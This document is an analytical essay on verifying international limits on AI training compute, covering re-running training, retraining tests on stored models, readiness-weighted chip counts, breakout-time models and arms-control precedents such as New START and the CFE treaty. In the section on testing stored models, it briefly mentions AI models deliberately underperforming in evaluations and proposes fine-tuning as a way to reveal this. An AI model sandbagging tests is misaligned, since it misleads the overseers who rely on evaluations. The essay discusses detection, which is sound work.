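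Repeating training takes a lot of compute. For the model trained with 9 × 10^25 FLOP, repeating just 1% of the run would take about 26 days on 1,000 trusted H100s at 40% utilisation, so inspectors would probably repeat much less. Baker and colleagues warn that a developer might design code or data to pass such partial checks, and they call for research into how to detect this.

Even a perfect record covers only the training that the developer declared. Someone could copy a checkpoint and train it on other chips, and the registered files would look the same. Inspectors need to account for the chips to rule this out.

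An early checkpoint may be more adaptable than the finished model, so a developer should declare every checkpoint, and an evaluator should be free to choose which one to start from.

### Testing a model with a fixed budget of further training

An evaluator can find out how far a stored model is from a forbidden capability by training it further and measuring the result. No published inspection scheme seems to describe such a test in full. The closest suggestion, from the AI Futures Project, is to fine-tune models on AI research tasks to reveal whether they deliberately underperform in tests.

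An inspection could work as follows:

1. The evaluator confirms by hash that the weights are the registered ones and tests the model as it is.
2. A skilled team trains it further in a secure facility, with a fixed limit on compute, preparation time and data.
3. The evaluator tests the model again, with a fixed amount of inference per answer.
4. Both sides confirm the destruction of the retrained weights, which may be more dangerous than the original, and the evaluator reports the result.

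The test could keep both sides' secrets safe by using trusted execution environments, which are protected areas of a chip that run only code both sides have approved. Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips could withstand a well-resourced government.

The test will usually use much less compute than the model's owner could. A trusted facility with 1,000 H100s can deliver about 10^24 FLOP in 30 days at 40% utilisation. At the same utilisation, a country with 100,000 H100s can deliver about 6 × 10^26 in 180 days, which is 600 times as much. The test can show that a model is close to the forbidden level, but it can't show that such a country would be unable to bring the model to that level. Evaluators could run the test with several amounts of compute and extrapolate the trend, but a factor of 600 is a long way to extrapolate when new methods can bring sudden gains.

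As with OpenAI's retraining of gpt-oss, a failed test shows only that one team could not produce the capability with one budget and one set of methods. How reassuring that is depends on how often the test would succeed if the capability were within reach. Suppose inspectors initially put the chance that it is at 50%. If the test succeeds 80% of the time when the capability is within reach, a failure lowers that chance to 17%. If it succeeds only 30% of the time, a failure lowers the chance only to 41%. Nobody seems to have measured this success rate.

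Inspectors could test the team on other models that are known to reach a similar capability with the same budget. If the team fails with those too, its failure with the inspected model means little. Using several independent teams would also help. *AViD Workshop 2026* reports that outside evaluators often have few resources and limited insight into how developers build their models, so their failure may be weak evidence about what the developer could do.

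### What inspections give away

All these checks collect information that companies and governments want to keep secret. Daley, in War on the Rocks (2026), considers an agreement under which the United States and China would declare and monitor all training runs above a threshold. Inspectors checking compliance might look at chip inventories, connections, utilisation and network traffic, and could then learn how fast a country can mobilise its compute, where its bottlenecks are, which sites do national-security work and how a laboratory organises its training.

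Daley mainly argues that solving one verification problem can make another worse. Better analysis helps inspectors detect more violations, but it also lets them extract more secrets from the same data. A series of summary reports might reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments. Governments must also consider what future AI systems could infer from data that inspectors store today. Restricting the data leaves more uncertainty about compliance, which opponents of the agreement can use to demand more inspections.

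Designs that limit disclosure address part of this problem, and the main ones predate Daley's article. In Cankaya's system, confidential data never leaves the monitored site, even in encrypted form, and the operator receives a copy of everything the taps send out. Baker and colleagues also build their proposals around confidential checking, and warn that unrestrained verification could expose sensitive information and concentrate power. Daley asks for much the same property, under the name "filterability", so that the inspected country can confirm what inspectors collected, kept and passed on. Daley considers it still conjecture whether any system could guarantee this against a hostile state.

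A readiness-weighted count sharpens the conflict because it reveals how quickly a country can mobilise its compute. In the earlier example, a country's stored chips count as 16,700 over 180 days and 33,300 over 360 days. Anyone who saw both figures could work out that the country has 50,000 chips in storage and needs 120 days to start them. Computers in a secure facility could instead report only whether the total is below an agreed limit, which would reveal much less.

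Someone still has to verify the figures that go into the calculation. A hash can hide the contents of a training log, but an inspector who measures a site's spare power or counts its missing cables sees the site's weaknesses directly. Limited disclosure therefore works better for checks on workloads and models than for checks on readiness.

Governments will also have to decide how much uncertainty they can accept. Daley cites the negotiations over a nuclear test ban in early 1963 as a precedent. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so the two sides discussed on-site inspections. The Soviet Union offered three a year and the United States asked for seven, but neither number came from a technical calculation. The treaty signed that year left out underground tests, which needed inspections most. An AI agreement could make a similar compromise by covering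 large new training runs and leaving out short runs on stored models.

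## Turning the count into a limit

A limit on available compute has to stop a country from finishing a forbidden training run before others can act. The others must detect the breach and then respond to it, so the horizon should be as long as these two steps take together:

horizon = detection delay + response delay

Suppose inspectors visit each site every 30 days and need another 60 days to confirm a suspicion, and rival governments need 90 days to restart their own training. The horizon is then 180 days, and under the weighting formula a stored chip that is 120 days from use counts as a third of a chip. If inspectors checked camera images every day instead of visiting monthly, the horizon would shrink to about 150 days and the same chip would count as a fifth of a chip. Faster inspection therefore allows more lenient rules on storage. Nuclear inspectors instead set their detection time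 to match a material's conversion time.

The horizon also determines how high the limit can be:

highest safe count = forbidden training compute / (utilisation × horizon)

At 40% utilisation over 180 days, keeping a country below 10^27 FLOP requires limiting its weighted count to about 163,000 H100-equivalents. Keeping it below 3 × 10^26 FLOP requires a limit of about 49,000. Both figures are illustrations.

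### How the time to respond shrinks

Other countries may have less time than they need. Gan models a pause between a leading country and a follower six months behind it. Both stop improving their models but continue their safety research. The follower then secretly resumes work at full speed, while the leader stays paused until it finds out and restarts. Unless the pause was due to end sooner anyway, the leader keeps its lead only if:

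detection delay + response delay < catch-up time

Catch-up time is how long the follower needs to reach the level at which the leader stopped. It is longer than the six-month lead because the follower advances partly through its own research and partly by picking up the leader's methods, which Gan calls diffusion. Once the leader stands still, the follower has less and less to learn from it. If the follower's own research proceeds at a constant speed, and u is the ratio of diffusion to own research when the leader stops, then:

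catch-up time / lead = (1 + u) × ln(1 + u) / u

If diffusion accounts for 80% of the follower's progress, u is 4 and the ratio is about 2, so a six-month lead gives a catch-up time of about 12 months. Gan takes the values for the lead and the catch-up time from a scenario by the AI Futures Project and fits the rest of the model to them.

During the pause, installed compute continues to double every six months. Gan assumes that research speed grows with the square root of compute, so the follower's potential research speed doubles every year. If the follower breaks the agreement later, it starts from the same capability but with more chips, so it catches up faster, even though the visible gap between the two countries has not changed.

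| Months into the pause | Catch-up time (months) | Weight of chips 180 days from use |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 51% |
| 6 | 10.25 | 42% |
| 12 | 8.61 | 31% |
| 18 | 7.10 | 17% |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0% |

The last column, which is an illustration and not part of Gan's model, applies the weighting formula with a horizon equal to the catch-up time, the longest horizon that could still leave time for a response. A treaty that fixed the weight at 51% on the first day would be badly out of date after two years. Fixed inspection standards have the same problem. In Gan's example, a follower breaks the agreement after 12 months and inspectors detect this ten months later. This meets the 12-month standard that was adequate at the start, but the follower caught up more than a month before the inspectors detected the violation.

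A treaty could instead fix the formula and have the parties review the horizon at set dates. It could also limit the total number of chips. Gan treats the growth of compute as given, but in this model, a limit that held the stock constant would stop catch-up time from shrinking. In practice, better training methods would probably keep shortening it.

### How long both sides would pay for monitoring

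Gan also calculates how long the two countries would find the agreement worth its cost. In the example, each country values cooperation at 2.5, a breakout that nobody answers at 3.2, and an open race at 1.0. If inspectors catch a violator in time, the other country restarts and the violator ends up in the race. Cheating stops being attractive once the chance of timely detection reaches:

(3.2 − 2.5) / (3.2 − 1.0) = 32%

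As catch-up time shrinks, inspectors must monitor more intensively to keep a 32% chance of detecting a breach in time. Cooperation is worth only 1.5 more than a race, so neither country will pay more than 1.5 for monitoring. At the price Gan assumes, monitoring costs more than that once catch-up time falls below 6.89 months, which happens 18.9 months into the pause. An agreement could therefore use 6.89 months as a minimum breakout time, if its members accepted Gan's inputs.

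The date depends heavily on those inputs. It moves from month 18.9 to month 10.9 if the leader needs two months to restart, and to month 31.8 if monitoring costs half as much. If monitoring costs twice as much, the countries would never agree to the pause. They also wouldn't agree if the follower had as much compute as the leader, because the follower would then catch up in 4.4 months.

Gan chose the values of cooperation, breakout and racing for illustration, not from evidence. The model also assumes that inspectors never raise false alarms and that the leader loses its position as soon as the follower draws level. The second assumption is doubtful even within the model, where the leader would still be first to build AI better than top human experts if it restarted on schedule after 36 months. The model also leaves out stored chips, so the follower can use all its installed compute at once.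 The exact dates therefore mean little. It is much safer to conclude that catch-up time shrinks as compute grows, which Gan finds in every variant that starts with any time to respond.

A 32% chance of detection also gives weak protection. It deters a government that weighs gains and losses as Gan assumes, but a government that cheats anyway has a 68% chance of going undetected. Reducing that chance to 10% at the start of the pause would take about six times as much monitoring, which is more than three times as much as either country would pay for.

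### Treaties with separate limits

Two arms control treaties offer a simpler alternative to a continuous weight. Each sets one limit on weapons ready for use and a higher limit on the total.

New START, the more recent example, is a nuclear treaty between the United States and Russia. Its text, published by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, allowed each side 700 deployed long-range missiles and heavy bombers. A separate limit allowed each side 800 missile launchers and bombers in total, whether deployed or not. Negotiators added this limit during the talks, according to the U.S. Department of Defense. The Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* explains that the limit was meant to prevent a breakout in which one side activated a large reserve of launchers and bombers.

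The treaty did not limit spare missiles, which mattered less because it limited the launchers they would need. Each spare missile had a unique identifier and had to stay at specified sites away from the launchers, and the parties banned systems for reloading launchers rapidly. An AI agreement could similarly limit data-centre power and monitor stored chips without limiting their number, because an owner could run only as many as the power supply allowed.

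New START also applied a steep fixed discount to heavy bombers, counting each as one warhead although it can carry 16 to 20. Sixty bombers therefore counted as 60 warheads but could carry up to 1,200. Neither side normally keeps nuclear weapons on its bombers, so inspectors would have found nothing to count. Warheads in storage did not count. Experts cited in Reuters' *'New Start' nuclear treaty expires, removing key constraints on Russia and US* expect that within a couple of years each side could deploy hundreds more warheads than the treaty allowed. Many of these would presumably come from storage.

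The 1990 *Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE)* came closer to limiting readiness. It allowed NATO and the Soviet-led group 20,000 tanks each, with no more than 16,500 in active units, and each side had to keep the rest in designated permanent storage sites. The Federation of American Scientists' *Article III*, a commentary on the treaty's counting rules and limits, explains the limit on active tanks as a further check on either side's ability to launch a large-scale attack.

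The Federation of American Scientists' *Article IX* describes the storage rules, which required each site to have a continuous fence with no more than three gates for equipment. Apart from small numbers for maintenance, an owner had to give 42 days' notice before removing anything, and each group could have at most 550 stored tanks outside the sites at once. Tanks stored anywhere else counted as active. If a country removed tanks without notice to prepare a surprise attack, the breach would be visible before any fighting began. Similar rules for chips could shorten the detection delay, because inspectors would not have to wait for signs of training.

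The negotiators also anticipated ways around the limits. Weapons awaiting disposal did not count, so the treaty capped them at 250 or 1% of a country's holdings, whichever was greater, to prevent countries from stockpiling weapons by labelling them for disposal. Each group could have only 740 bridge-laying vehicles in active units because these help an attacking force cross difficult terrain quickly. For AI, the nearest equivalent to these vehicles may be networking equipment, which stored chips need before they can be used in a large training run.

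The parties still disagreed about what to count. The Soviet Union argued that the treaty didn't cover tanks belonging to its naval infantry and coastal defence forces, and this held up ratification for several months. Parties to an AI agreement could have the same dispute over military data centres.

Neither treaty still limits Russian and American forces. New START inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends* (2026). No new treaty seems to have replaced it. In August, Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) said Russia and the United States had lived without arms control for half a year. Blinova's *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid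 EU Militarization* (2026), written for the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reports that the Russian, Chinese and American leaders agreed in Shenzhen on the need to reduce nuclear risks.

Russia left the conventional forces treaty in November 2023 and blamed NATO's enlargement, according to Reuters' *Russia formally withdraws from key post-Cold War European armed forces treaty* (2023). The Arms Control Association reported that NATO states planned to suspend participation from 7 December. The treaty's official status record, the Government of the Netherlands' *Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe*, lists suspensions by Belgium and Belarus. By then, the parties had destroyed more than 72,000 pieces of equipment, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Formally Withdraws From CFE Treaty*. The two treaties show that rivals can agree on separate limits and apply them for years,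 but they are poor evidence that such limits survive a breakdown in relations.

### Four designs applied to two countries

An AI agreement could limit the weighted total, the full number of chips, or breakout time, or it could set separate limits on running chips and total chips. The same country could comply with one of these limits and break another. Suppose country X has 120,000 H100-equivalents, all serving users, that could be switched to training in seven days. Country Y has 60,000 in the same state and another 100,000 in storage that would take 120 days to bring into use. X has no suitable model and would need 10^27 FLOP to reach the forbidden capability. Y has a stored model that needs 3 × 10^26 FLOP more. Both have their training data ready. The countries and the limits in the table are invented, and the calculations assume 40% utilisation.

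| Design | Limit | Country X | Country Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| One weighted total | 100,000 over 180 days | Over, at 115,300 | Within, at 91,000 |
| Full count of every chip | 150,000 | Within, at 120,000 | Over, at 160,000 |
| Separate limits | 100,000 running, 150,000 in total | Over the running limit | Over the total limit |
| Minimum breakout time | 180 days | Within, at 251 days | Too short, at 132 days |

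A limit on the weighted count permits Y, the country that could break out sooner. X has the higher count, but Y needs less than a third as much training. To keep the breakout time at 180 days or more, the limit would have to be about 163,000 for X and 49,000 for Y. A single limit of 100,000 is stricter than necessary for X and about twice as high as it should be for Y. Separate limits would solve this, but Y would be unlikely to accept less than a third of X's limit just because it has the better model.

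Y breaches both the limit on the full count and the minimum breakout time. It exceeds the limit on the full count because of its stockpile, but even without the stockpile its breakout time would be 153 days, which is too short.

### What each design rewards

Under the weighted total, X can comply by moving about 24,400 chips into storage rather than giving any up. This reduces its count to 100,000 and lengthens its breakout time from 251 days to 274. Y still has room for another 27,000 stored chips. With a horizon of 150 days and the same limit, each stored chip would count as only a fifth, and Y could add about 114,000. At 120 days or less, it could add as many as it liked. A steep discount therefore rewards stockpiling. The extra chips may be harmless within the horizon, but they could all go into use if the agreement lapsed, much like the stored warheads that New START did not count.

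A full count removes the reward for switching chips off. It is also easier to verify, because inspectors don't have to estimate delays and owners can't gain by exaggerating them. But it gives Y no reason to keep its chips in storage. After scrapping 10,000 chips, Y could legally install the other 90,000 and use them to serve customers. Its breakout time would then fall from 132 days to about 66.

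With separate limits, X would have to take 20,000 chips out of service and Y would have to give up 10,000. Y could run no more than 100,000 chips, so its breakout time could not fall below about 95 days. The gap of 50,000 chips between the two limits still leaves some room for stockpiling, but the gap is fixed. Inspectors would need to establish whether a chip is in approved storage, which is easier than establishing a delay in days.

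A minimum breakout time is the limit most closely tied to the danger, and it gives owners a reason to make their chips slower to activate. But a country can fall below the minimum without doing anything, which is a serious weakness in a legal limit. If somebody published Y's model, X's breakout time would drop from 251 days to 80 overnight. Even without a leak, X would be in breach in less than four months if the training compute it needed fell by a factor of three a year, the trend that Scher and colleagues cite for new models. Inspectors would also need to assess stored models, and a failed test proves little about them.

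Separate limits therefore seem the most practical legal rule, because a government can tell whether it is complying and what it must do if it isn't. Negotiators could use estimated breakout times to set both limits and revise them at regular reviews. The weighted count would help with those estimates but would not itself be a limit.

A relative threshold for further training, such as the EU's one-third criterion, favours owners of large models because a larger original run allows more added training. If a treaty used such a threshold, countries would have a reason to make their first training runs as large as possible.

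The conventional forces treaty dealt with a similar problem by combining a percentage limit with a fixed one. Without giving notice, an owner could remove for maintenance up to 10% of the equipment in each category at a storage site or ten items, whichever was less. An AI agreement could allow further training with up to a third of a model's original compute or 10^24 FLOP, whichever is less. These numbers are only illustrative, and even 10^24 FLOP may be too much for a highly adaptable model.

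### The case against counting and capping AI

Dodge and Hochberg (2026) reject all such limits in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*. They call it a category error to count and cap AI as if it were a class of weapons. They describe AI as a general-purpose capability, and argue that countries really compete over inputs such as chips, factories, skilled people and energy. The same model can write a legal brief and then a phishing campaign without changing an inspector's inventory. They conclude that neither inspections nor ceilings can work for computing time, model weights, talent or electricity. They disclose that Anthropic's Claude largely wrote the section containing this argument and that they edited it.

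The legal brief example is a good argument against trying to verify how people use a model, but a much weaker one against limits on training, which apply however people later use the model. Inspectors can also count chips and measure a site's power supply, although they may miss hidden chips.

A stronger reason to treat AI differently from weapons is that most AI chips do useful work, while a country can store a tank without losing any civilian service. A limit of 100,000 running chips would reduce X's capacity to serve users by a sixth.

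Dodge and Hochberg also expect China to cheat while American courts and institutions make the United States comply. They add that China is behind in the most capable models and the hardware to run them, so it would gain if everyone slowed down. Nuclear arms control suggests that countries that are behind do not always want limits. Reuters reports that China refuses to join talks with Russia and the United States because it has an estimated 600 warheads, while they have around 4,000 each.

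Their best historical example is the Treaty of Versailles, which limited German forces after the First World War. Other governments knew that Germany was violating it but did nothing effective, so inspection could not have fixed the delay in responding. Gan's model has a similar weakness. When the model uses the catastrophe risks from the AI Futures Project's scenario, the leading country would at first rather stay paused than restart a race with an 80% chance of catastrophe. Its threat to respond becomes credible only after about six months of safety research, and in this version the two countries would support the agreement only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

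Dodge and Hochberg want the United States and its allies to deny China, Russia, Iran and North Korea access to chips, cloud services, manufacturing technology and expertise. They cite estimates that control of these inputs could last five to ten years. But they also say governments enforce such controls poorly today, citing alleged fraud over the destination of servers in Singapore and attempts by Chinese organisations to get restricted chips through cloud services. They also propose controlling chips that are already abroad, which would require much of the same tracking as a treaty. Unlike a treaty, though, export controls have the advantage of not needing a rival's consent.

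Such controls could also support an agreement. In Gan's model, slowing the follower's own research by a quarter lengthens catch-up time from 12 months to 13.5, and halving diffusion lengthens it to 14.9. Either would give the leader more time to respond to a breach, but the follower would still catch up.

A more modest agreement could aim only for warning. Both countries would declare and monitor large training runs without having to agree on how capable each model may become. Daley, in War on the Rocks, calls this a weaker bargain than a cap on capability but still useful, because both countries could continue development while reducing the risk of surprise. Daley expects it to appeal to governments that doubt a lead would last. A country that expected to keep its lead permanently would have little reason to join, although one that was behind might welcome the warning.

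A compute limit can give useful warning without measuring capability exactly. Scher and colleagues set their thresholds low because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model, and their agreement allows the thresholds to change. In the example, Y needs 132 days to reach the forbidden capability. If inspectors notice within 30 days, other countries have 102 days to respond. If Y's model then needs only half the remaining training they expected, they still have about 50 days.

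The margin disappears for a highly adaptable model, because Y could finish the training in about a week, possibly before the next monthly inspection.
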